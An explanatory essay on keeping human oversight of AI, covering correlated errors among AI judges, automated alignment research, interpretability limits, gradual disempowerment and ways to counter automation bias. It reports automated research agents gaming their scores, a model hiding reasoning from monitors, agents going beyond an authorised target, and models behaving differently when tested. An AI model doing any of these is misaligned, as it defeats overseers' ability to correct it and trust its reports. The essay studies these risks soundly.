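Finding out what the screen has missed is also hard. The 9,900 unflagged records contain four bad ones, so reviewers who read 100 at random have about a 4% chance of finding any. For an even chance, they would have to read nearly 1,600. A small sample would usually reveal a problem only if the screen were much worse. Even if it had missed 300 bad records, a sample of 100 would contain none of them about one time in 20.

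Some of the workers in Argentina had this kind of job. They confirmed or corrected the decisions of an algorithm that an online marketplace used to flag inappropriate content. They could clear a listing that had been wrongly flagged, but the task gave them no occasion to find a bad listing that the algorithm had missed.

### Whether a second evaluator helps

The laboratory might add a second screen, built on another company's model. Suppose that it also misses 20% of the bad records. If the two screens' mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%, or 0.8 of the 20 records on average. If they always make the same mistakes, the second screen adds nothing. For cases in between, the calculation uses the correlation between their errors, ρ (rho), which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. With q as the share that each screen misses:

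share missed by both = q² + ρ × q × (1 − q)

| Correlation between the screens' errors | Bad records missed by both, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.21 | 1.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 4 |

The two middle values come from Hossain and colleagues, who gave AI judges pairs of answers that already had trusted verdicts. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small models that each used two styles of instruction. The average correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, was 0.21. They calculate the effective number of independent judges by dividing the panel size, n, by 1 + (n − 1) × ρ, which gives about 3.5 for ten judges.

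Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were much more accurate, with 91–93% of verdicts correct, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On a second set of pairs, about the safety of answers, the three were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

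A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. Hossain and colleagues warn that the number measures how much independent information a panel contains and doesn't predict how often the majority is right. On the first set of pairs, the three leading models voted correctly in 93.3% of cases, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven strong and weak models. The mixed panel contained nearly four judges' worth of independent information, but it did better only on the safety pairs.

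Part of the correlation between judges' errors may come from mistakes in the trusted verdicts. If a verdict is wrong, every judge that gets the case right appears to make the same error. Hossain and colleagues checked this for their ten small models by reversing up to 10% of the verdicts at random, which hardly changed the result. Wrong verdicts could matter more for judges that are right over 90% of the time, since even a few would make up a large share of those judges' apparent errors.

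*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also found that models share errors. When two of the 71 models tested both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to grade the others' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. They overrated models from their own company the most.

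*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine judges from seven model families amounted to about two independent votes, and that using more than five judges added almost nothing. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two different kinds of AI judge also made correlated errors. Possible explanations include shared training, overly literal reading, and disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct answers, but the data were not enough to tell them apart.

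People also share errors, particularly if they have all learned the same guidelines, so replacing the second screen with a second team of reviewers would not guarantee independence. A different kind of evidence may be more useful. When a panel of judges accepts a factual claim but the risk of a shared mistake is high, *JuryProbe* (2026) has the claim checked against evidence instead of asking more judges. The retailer's reviewers do the same when they look in the payments database.

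### Automated researchers with a score to improve

In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme reported an attempt to automate research on a problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so the researchers studied a small version of the problem, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. In the worst case, the stronger model becomes only as good as its teacher. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

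(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score of a student trained on correct answers − teacher's score)

If the teacher got 60% of questions right and a student trained on correct answers got 80%, another student that scored 75% would have recovered three quarters of the gap.

As a baseline, two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues then gave the problem to nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. They recovered 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

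This is an impressive result on the chosen measure, but the comparison favours the agents. The two people were adjusting known methods, while the agents could search for new ones and submit as many attempts as they liked for scoring. With that many attempts, some high scores will be partly luck, so tests on new material are more informative. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production systems, they found no statistically significant improvement. They tested only one idea, with a simple way of scoring, so a better attempt might succeed.

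In early runs, Wen and colleagues prescribed a sequence of steps, from proposing an idea to planning, coding and training, and the agents did worse than when they organised the work themselves. Left alone, an agent would run a small test of a doubtful assumption before starting a long experiment. The researchers did not confirm this finding at full scale. In their main experiment, they found that it helped to start each agent in a different, vaguely described direction, because otherwise the agents soon converged on a few ideas.

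Taylor's managers controlled machinists by prescribing each step. These researchers gave up control of the steps and relied on the score instead, so the score had to capture everything they wanted. It didn't quite do that, and some agents exploited patterns in the data or weaknesses in the scoring to score well without solving the problem. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, but they detected them and disqualified the results.

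### Automated researchers under an AI monitor

A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), applied the approach to ten known faults in AI models' behaviour, including deception, invented facts and giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Teams of five agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train each fault out of a small model. They worked for up to 48 hours and tried to improve the model's scores on several public tests at once.

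Chen and colleagues found that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. These methods also worked on larger models and improved results on a test the agents had never seen, which makes it less likely that the agents had merely learned to pass particular tests.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. But the people never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as support for a division of labour, in which people choose or build the tests, agents find promising methods and people refine them, rather than as a direct contest.

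In the August study, starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. This seems to conflict with the April study, where starting directions helped. But the April directions were vague and served mainly to make the agents explore different approaches, whereas in August each run given a human idea started from one specific proposal. All the August agents, with or without a human idea, had also first read a survey of earlier research.

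AI also did much of the checking. Before each experiment, one monitor checked the agent's code for rule violations, and another compared the code with the agent's written description of its method. After the runs, a monitor read all 1,601 records for signs of cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 then examined each suspicious record in full and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4% of all records. Most of these agents had tried to benefit from chance variation in the scores, and none of the 39 produced a method that the study reported as its best.

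The agents and the model that confirmed the cheating were both Claude Opus 4.8. If they have the same blind spots, the monitor may have missed kinds of cheating that the agents would regard as acceptable. The true rate could therefore be higher than the 2.4% that the monitor found. In its summary of the study, Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because the model still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. It adds that future models might not do so.

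Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours finding training data to correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. The score that Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve and the final result both came from the same automated audit, in which a model plays out difficult situations with the model under test. A method that does well on this audit could still leave faults that the audit doesn't test for.

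### Research without an agreed score

Both Anthropic studies used problems with a score that agents could try to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on problems without one. It used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Two agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 each received one question, six days, $3,000 for use of the model and additional money for computing. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

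The authors rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their initial ideas resembled the authors' own. But they gave up on those ideas after small, weak tests and presented their failures as general findings. One author objected to the "huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts to the claim that no attempt could work.

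The agents also had AI reviewers. In fifteen rounds of revision, their own reviewing component never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the authors later found, such as data the agent had picked by hand. But it listed the serious faults among many small ones, and the agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims. It was also too generous, usually giving a "weak reject" to work that the authors rejected outright. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

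Kirgis and colleagues point out that neither paper deserved to be accepted, so the AI reviewers may reject everything. Testing this would require giving them good papers as well. AI checking did work for a narrower task. On five occasions, a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, and the agent in charge caught it each time.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI system had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less receptive to a different approach. Several of the project's leaders acknowledge that they were known to doubt that AI would soon improve itself without limit. Still, a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same failures, and the project team plans to test stronger models.

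### What people still decided

People had a part in all three projects, though they made different decisions.

| Decision | April study | August study | Case studies by Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to work on | Researchers chose the problem | Researchers chose the ten faults | The original authors set the questions |
| What counts as success | Researchers chose the score, data and models | Researchers chose the tests and the limits on side effects | The original authors used their own judgement |
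| Where to start | Researchers gave each agent a rough direction | Agents chose, except in runs that began with a human idea | Agents chose |
| Which methods to try | Agents chose | Agents chose, within rules that researchers set | Agents chose |
| Whether an agent cheated | Researchers disqualified the results | AI monitors applied the researchers' rules | The project team read the records |

The researchers in the April study proposed research directions, defined the score, built the tests and threw out results that agents had obtained by cheating. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described proposing directions as "the only meaningful role a human played" and suggested in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that research could largely run itself once models can do this too. But without the researchers' other work, some of the highest scores would have been meaningless. In the August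 study, agents did as well when they chose their own starting point, so choosing a direction may be one of the easier parts to hand over.

Anthropic instead concludes from its April results that the main difficulty in safety research may shift from thinking of ideas to evaluating them. It also says people must inspect both the results and the methods, at least while they can still understand them. Whoever chooses the tests limits which faults automated researchers can correct, just as the designer of a screen limits what reviewers can find. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to improve when a fault is so new or rare that nobody has built a test for it.

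Choosing good tests also takes skill, because a researcher has to foresee how a method could score well without working. Researchers probably learn much of this skill by running experiments that go wrong. If agents run the experiments, new researchers may have fewer chances to learn it, although none of these studies examined that.

A laboratory might then be tempted to let a model choose the tests as well, but it would have trouble establishing whether the model was fit to do so. Safety researchers interviewed for Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* knew of no public test of whether a model is ready to do their kind of work, and no agreed standard for passing one.

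## Systems that nobody can fully inspect

Taylor spent years turning what machinists knew into a slide rule, from which a planner could read that a harder metal needed a slower cut. Dividing the work this way moved control from workers to planners. When a laboratory lets a model choose its safety tests, the model may choose well, but nobody wrote its method down and nobody can fully reconstruct it. Control may therefore leave the workers without passing to anyone else.

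### The argument

Four claims together lead to this conclusion:

1. Factory organisers gained control of the work by acquiring knowledge that only the workers had had.
2. Nobody writes the process that a trained model follows, and people can read only part of it.
3. When such a model takes over a step of oversight, it replaces the overseer's knowledge of that step, and the organiser doesn't acquire the knowledge either.
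4. An organiser who doesn't know how a step works can't control it.

Suppose the retailer trains its selection tool on five years of its reviewers' decisions. The reviewers knew that one courier often marked parcels as delivered before they arrived, so they rarely treated a complaint about that courier as suspicious. The tool may have learned the same thing, or some other pattern that happened to give the same results. After the reviewers leave, the head of operations has a tool that chooses records much as they did, but he has never heard about the courier. If the courier changes its practice, nobody at the retailer will know that the selection should change too.

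*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control because AI disrupts what they were doing, even if no AI gains control. Having power over something is also not enough for control. In the paper's example, a farmer who can't cook stays hungry after a great harvest.

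### What the factory's organiser knew

The first claim leaves out other sources of an employer's power. Factory owners could dismiss workers and choose machines even if they didn't understand the work. The developers of numerical control took over machinists' planning without appreciating how much the machinists knew.

Ownership gave employers the authority to issue orders, but they needed knowledge to tell which orders made sense. Taylor's managers had full authority over the lathe department but couldn't judge for themselves whether he or the men were right. So the claim holds in a narrower form: organisers needed knowledge to turn their authority into effective control. Similarly, the head of operations can switch off the selection tool whenever he likes but may not know when he should.

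### How much of a model people can read

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Their survey covers mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms that produce a model's behaviour. If researchers could read those mechanisms well enough, developers could also specify what models learn.

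Researchers have made real progress in inspecting neural networks. They first studied individual units. In networks trained on images, the first layers responded to edges and deeper layers to increasingly complex patterns. In language networks, some units tracked brackets, quotation marks or the length of a line. But a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe the model's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. By mid-2024 they could do this for models with billions of adjustable numbers.

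Understanding part of a model can be enough to answer a particular question. If the retailer's vendor found a feature that tracked the length of a customer's message, it could suppress the feature and see whether the tool's selections changed. It would then know whether the tool relied on message length, even if it didn't understand the rest of the model. Suppressing the feature matters because a model may contain information that it doesn't use.

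But sparse autoencoders can produce duplicate features, and rerunning them from a different random start can produce different features. Barez and colleagues also warn that a partial or wrong explanation can create false confidence. They say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the most important failures, including a model that behaves well during training while pursuing something else. They add that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them could widen as models grow. Developers increasingly use language models to interpret other models, as Transformer reports, so some explanations also come from systems that people can only partly inspect.

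Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and people and AI monitors can search this text for signs of trouble. The monitor that looked for cheating among Anthropic's automated researchers relied on it. But the text may leave out things that influenced the result. According to Transformer, Anthropic found that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, left out key information it had used. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* mentions a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents.

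OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its GPT-6 Astra model in September, reports that people can monitor Astra's reasoning less well than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The tests were mostly artificial, and OpenAI has seen no evidence that the model hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. The company still concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading what they write.

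Astra nevertheless did better than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests of behaviour. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. It may have misbehaved less, but to the extent that the flags depended on written reasoning, some of the fall could have come from reasoning that revealed less. Less informative reasoning therefore makes such results harder to interpret, even if the model has improved.

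People can usefully read part of a trained model. But neither method yet lets an organiser learn how a model chooses cases or reaches verdicts as thoroughly as Taylor's planners could learn how to cut metal, and one method became less reliable with a newer model.

### Relying on people whose minds are closed too

The head of operations never knew exactly how his reviewers reasoned, either. They sometimes picked a record on a hunch they couldn't explain, and the retailer still managed well. Hospitals, courts and banks also depend on the judgement of people they can't inspect, so it may seem unreasonable to require a model to be inspectable.

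In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Anthropic researcher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. When a colleague hands in a report, we look at the report, but we often also have good evidence that he was mostly trying to get it right rather than to please its readers. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI system, so people have to judge its output more strictly.

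Employers also have long experience of how people go wrong, and people can volunteer what they know. A reviewer who heard that the courier had changed its practice could mention it at lunch. The head of operations didn't need to understand the reviewer's hunches, because the reviewer understood enough to notice when they had stopped being useful.

The comparison doesn't always favour people. The retailer can give its selection tool the same record a thousand times, changing one detail each time, which no human reviewer would tolerate. Trust in colleagues can also be misplaced for years. Transformer reports that an influential 2006 paper on the cause of Alzheimer's disease contained clear evidence of fraud, yet the theory it supported guided research for nearly two decades. Transformer also warns that models could mislead a field much faster, because AI systems don't have to wait for slow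 experiments on living things.

Whether the third claim holds depends on what the organiser does with the overseers. If the reviewers stay after a selection tool is installed, keep reading full records and can say when the tool's choices look strange, the retailer keeps their knowledge, even though the head of operations hasn't acquired it. The retailer loses that knowledge when the reviewers leave or lose their skill, and when newcomers never develop it. Some influence passes to the tool's developer, who can retrain it for every customer at once but has never heard of the courier either.

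### Control without understanding

Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown what the drugs do. An organiser could treat a model the same way. Chin and colleagues argue that people can keep control of what they care about without directly controlling every AI system. But people do need a working loop in which they sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, which is close to effective control. A retailer that checks random payments, follows up complaints and can stop the agent has such a loop, even if nobody can explain how the agent works.

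Testing can also guide improvement. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, and Astra never did. The test measures what a model did rather than what it wrote about its reasons, so the decline in monitorability doesn't undermine it. But OpenAI designed the test itself, around a failure it already knew about, and a different test could give a different result.

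A perfect test score is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the refund agent handles 300 test cases without a mistake, the retailer can be about 95% confident that it makes mistakes in fewer than 1% of similar cases. At 10,000 refunds a week, that still allows for nearly 100 bad ones. The calculation also applies only if the real cases resemble the test cases. Transformer compares the problem to medicine, where about 90% of drugs tested on animals later fail in human trials. Unlike a drug, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

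The fourth claim is false as stated, because organisers can control results that they can measure even if they don't understand how a model produces them. But they can't reliably control what they can neither measure nor understand. This limit hardly matters for most refund payments, since anyone can look in the payments database. It matters more for harms that nobody has thought to test for, such as the agent becoming more generous to angry customers. An overseer who reads the records is the person most likely to notice such harms.

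### What people can check

A result is often easier to check than to produce, but how much easier depends on the kind of work. Carlsmith examines this for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, and divides work into three kinds by how people evaluate it. The last column of the table applies his division to the refund agent.

| Kind of work | How people tell whether it is good | Example from alignment research | Example at the retailer |
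|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a number | They look at the number | Making a model flatter its users less often | Reducing payments made without an identity check |
| Ordinary science | They run experiments, test predictions and check calculations | Finding out whether a training method works on a larger model | Finding out why the agent skips identity checks |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Working out what dangers future systems might pose | Deciding what it means to treat a customer unfairly |

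Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the first two kinds. Scientists disagree about how to interpret experiments, but fields such as physics and biology have made clear progress, and he thinks much alignment research resembles them. Conceptual research worries him more. People have argued about philosophy and politics for centuries and still disagree, so having "humans think about it" is a weak test of an AI system's answer. The difference is whether anyone can test an idea, however abstract it is. He points out that Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance that made predictions people could check.

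Dividing the evaluation into smaller steps may not help. A large team of ordinary online workers would struggle to judge a new paper in string theory, even if each person received one small part and could listen to AI systems debate it. In the factory, an organiser could divide a job because somebody understood how the parts fitted together, but the organiser of an evaluation like this may have nobody with that understanding.

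Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first, because people can check it. They could then use large amounts of it to develop interpretability tools, methods in which one model criticises another, and other ways to evaluate everything else better. The plan avoids circularity as long as people can test these tools. But they would have to test them mainly on questions with known answers and then trust them on questions without known answers, and Carlsmith acknowledges that experiments are harder to run in areas like philosophy. The plan also becomes much riskier if a model deliberately sabotages its work. People could then infer little from the model's good behaviour elsewhere and would have to rely on checking the work itself.

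Even experimental results may become harder to check. Anthropic says it can still interpret what its automated researchers did and why, but their ideas could become much harder to verify over time, or corrupted in ways that people struggle to catch. It calls the possible result an "alien science". A laboratory might then have a training method that scores well on every test, but no researcher can explain why it works.

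Work that nobody fully understands wouldn't always be a problem. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, even if no mathematician can follow all of it. But the check shows only that the conclusion follows, so somebody still has to decide whether it is the conclusion people needed. Most safety research has no proof to check, and researchers who don't know why a method works will find it harder to predict where it will fail.

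How soon people become unable to follow AI-run science also depends on their own skills. A reviewer who has read only summaries for two years will struggle to follow a forty-page record, even if the agent that produced it is no harder to understand than before. If researchers stop running their own experiments, they may lose the ability to follow a model's work sooner than they otherwise would.

Some people think that safely building an AI system far more capable than humans would require understanding it extremely well, just as rocket engineers must understand rockets. Carlsmith agrees that deep understanding is probably necessary, but he doesn't think humans must have it, since AI systems could be doing the building. He may be right about safety, but if no person understands the system, people control the project only as far as they have good reason to trust the AI systems that do.

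### When every part works as specified

The danger discussed so far is that a model makes a mistake nobody notices. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their economies, cultures and governments even if each AI system meets its specification.

On this account, these institutions serve people reasonably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions need human work. Labour has received about 60% of national income in the United States for over a century, and a government funded by workers' taxes has a reason to keep them productive. It also needs police officers and soldiers, who may refuse an order. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work, other states could become more like these oil states.

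Competition would push institutions away from close human oversight without anyone planning it. A company that insists on such oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. Firms and workers also have little reason to invest in a skill they expect AI to take over, so the skill may disappear before AI can replace it.

Humans could keep formal authority despite these changes. Politicians would still pass laws, but AI systems would advise them, draft the text and apply it. Oversight boards would also keep meeting, though Kulveit and colleagues suspect the boards would need more AI to review the systems' decisions.

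Suppose every large retailer uses an agent to handle refund claims, customers use their own agents to make them, and the regulator has a model summarise the complaints. The retailers' terms grow longer and more complicated, because only agents read them. Each system follows its instructions, but after ten years no person can say whether customers get a fair deal. Keeping people involved might not prevent this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that teams of humans and AI assistants will probably compete with people before fully autonomous agents do. If such teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values even with a person in every team.

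Critics reply that somebody would keep control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes its author calls very rough, argues that the convincing versions of the scenario either require AI systems that don't do what people want or end with a few people holding most of the power. Owners would still receive the profits, and heads of government could ask honest AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. On this view, Braverman's account of the factory largely holds, because control would pass from workers to those who own and direct the machines, which would still be bad for most people.

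A similar disagreement arose in an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. One participant said he had little idea what the companies he held shares in were doing, and suspected that many chief executives didn't understand most of what went on in their own companies. Another agreed but pointed out that companies still serve their shareholders quite well. This is good evidence that owners can benefit from work they don't understand. But human managers and auditors understand parts of a company's work, and it is less clear that owners would still benefit if AI systems replaced them too.

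*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that handing decisions to AI is not necessarily a loss. If control means reliably achieving one's goals, people could gain effective control by using an AI system that is more competent than they are and really does pursue their interests. But they would need grounds for believing that it pursues their interests, and asking an AI adviser helps only if they can tell whether the adviser is honest. The disagreement is therefore largely about how well people will be able to test and inspect these systems.

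Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, societies slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas people have historically interpreted new technologies, fought over them and sometimes changed their course. He has a point, because customers can sue, workers can strike and voters can demand new laws. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would coordinate to stop the process, but they expect companies that profit from AI to use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion.

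The critics' most practical suggestion is to deal with problems as they appear, since a gradual process leaves time to study it. That works only if enough people can still recognise the problems and act on them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this ability might disappear. Institutions come to regard human deliberation as inefficient and delegate more decisions, people lose the capacity to make those decisions, and eventually they can no longer contest them. The paper calls the result irreversible, which seems too strong, because people can relearn skills and some harms are obvious to anyone. A customer will notice that her refund hasn't arrived, though she is much less likely to notice that the terms have slowly become worse for everyone over ten years.

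## Ways to keep skill and control

Organisations can reduce these losses, though most remedies address only one of them. Mitchell and colleagues propose more than twenty measures for people who supervise agents, including regular practice without AI, planted errors and rest breaks. They took most of these from research on automation and human-computer interaction, and a few are their own ideas. They did not test the measures on overseers. Other researchers have tested a few of them, with mixed results.

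### Practising without AI

Airlines have to decide how much their pilots need to fly by hand when an autopilot can do most of the flying. *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (Werfelman, 2022) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was drafting guidance because of persistent "vulnerabilities" in how crews managed automation. According to AVweb's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots*, one concern was that pilots who rely too much on automation may lack the skill to take over when they suddenly have to. The draft encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often on regular flights. The final version, the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), covers manual flying, monitoring and the management of automated systems.

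A regulator's recommendation isn't evidence that occasional manual flying preserves the skill, and it doesn't establish how much practice is enough. Practice on regular flights is also limited because a sensible crew will do it on a quiet flight, but a pilot may have to take over from the autopilot when something has already gone wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers, too, regularly do the underlying task without AI. For the retailer's reviewers, this means reading full records. Suppose a reviewer has 400 minutes a day for cases and spends eight minutes on each, so she finishes 50. If she also reads two full records a day, at half an hour each, she has time for only 42 of the eight-minute cases, about a sixth fewer than usual.

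Two ordinary records a day would still give her little practice at finding faults. If one record in 200 is bad, she will see a bad one about every 20 weeks. The retailer should therefore mix in old records with known faults and tell her afterwards what she missed, or she may repeat the same mistakes. Newcomers need more, because they have no skill to maintain yet. They could work only from full records for their first few months and get the tools later, although this makes them slower at the start.

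Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. The five reviewers might take turns spending a week on full records only. A week would give each reviewer time to get a feel for how the agent behaves, but she would then go four weeks without practice.

A cheaper option is to train overseers. Mitchell and colleagues want them to learn what kinds of error to expect, how to tell whether fluent output is correct, and how to notice when their attention is flagging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accurate expectations of a system's performance as one possible way to reduce automation bias. Skitka's students followed bad advice despite a general warning, so it would probably be more useful to show the reviewers last month's summaries that didn't mention that an identity check was missing, next to the full records.

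### Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer

An overseer who records her own view before seeing the AI's can't simply drift towards it. Researchers call steps like this cognitive forcing functions, meaning changes to a task that make people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested three of them online with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others saw it only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table gives the results for picking the ingredient.

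| | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | No AI to follow | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing steps recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy people lost by seeing its suggestion. Across all questions, the steps made no significant difference, which suggests that people also rejected some good advice. The three steps worked about equally well, so the experiment is not evidence that deciding first works better than the other two. When the AI was wrong, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chooses review tools by asking reviewers which they prefer may end up with less effective ones.

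Later studies tested whether it matters if professionals make their own judgement before seeing the AI's output. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 radiologists read animal X-rays with an AI that flagged possible findings. Those who saw the flags from the start agreed with 71% of them, compared with 65% for those who made a diagnosis first. Diagnosing first took no more time on average, but it did not make the radiologists more accurate overall (90% against 91%). Those who diagnosed first also rarely revised their findings, changing only 70 of 10,560 after they saw the AI's output. With so few radiologists, the study could have missed small differences in accuracy.

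People can still follow bad advice after forming their own view. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated a percentage from tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise theirs. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of an important threshold. These changes corrected 29 wrong answers and made 38 right ones wrong, so by this measure the experts would have done slightly better without the advice. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, or 38 of the 560 assessments. The AI may have been right in many of the 560, where it could not have misled anyone, so the rate among its mistakes was probably higher.

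Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's can be a disadvantage when the AI is very good. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to consult a version of GPT-4 either before or after forming their own opinion on difficult cases. Doctors who consulted it first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for treatment, doctors who consulted the AI first scored significantly higher, by about nine points. Doctors who judged first also took about a minute longer per case, though this too could be due to chance.

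The AI in this trial had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer. The transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so and that its analysis was biased towards the doctor's answer. A retailer that asks reviewers to judge first should therefore withhold the reviewers' answers from the AI tool until it has produced its own.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose asking overseers questions at important moments, such as what assumption an approval rests on. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of question on 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and a third did both. People who looked for assumptions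 accepted faulty work less often than those who considered changes, but neither group differed significantly from people who received no question.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions worked best. But after they adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people who received that question were less likely to judge the work correctly than people who received no question. Because the two analyses conflict, the experiment is weak support for adding such questions. Participants found the question about changes more helpful, although it did worse in the direct comparison.

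On this evidence, it would be hard to justify making reviewers judge all 50 daily cases before seeing the proposed verdicts. A small sample is easier to justify because it would let the retailer learn over time whether each reviewer's unaided skill is holding up and whether the proposed verdicts improve or worsen her decisions. The retailer could compare her first judgement with her final one and with what the full record shows. Everett and colleagues similarly used the doctors' first answers to measure how well they did without AI (75%).

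The tool could also offer advice only when it would help. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) re-examined an experiment on whether defendants should be released before trial, and found that people's first answer was already at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 66% of predictions. A tool that interrupted less would save time and leave more decisions to reviewers. But they might take the absence of advice as a sign that they were right, which is a form of automation bias.

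### Planted errors and limits on workload

Managers can check whether reviewers are paying attention by planting known errors among the AI's proposals. At the retailer, each reviewer sees 250 proposals a week, of which about five are wrong. If the engineers add another five wrong ones, about one in 25 is wrong instead of one in 50. Making errors less rare may also help reviewers stay attentive. The engineers have to make sure that any planted error a reviewer misses never reaches a customer or moves any money.

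Planted errors give only a rough estimate of one reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 12 of the 20 errors planted over four weeks, her catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%, which is too wide for the manager to tell whether she is careless or unlucky. If the five reviewers together catch 60 out of 100, the interval narrows to roughly 50–70%. Planted errors are therefore better for judging how the work is organised than for ranking reviewers. They also test only for faults that the engineers thought of.

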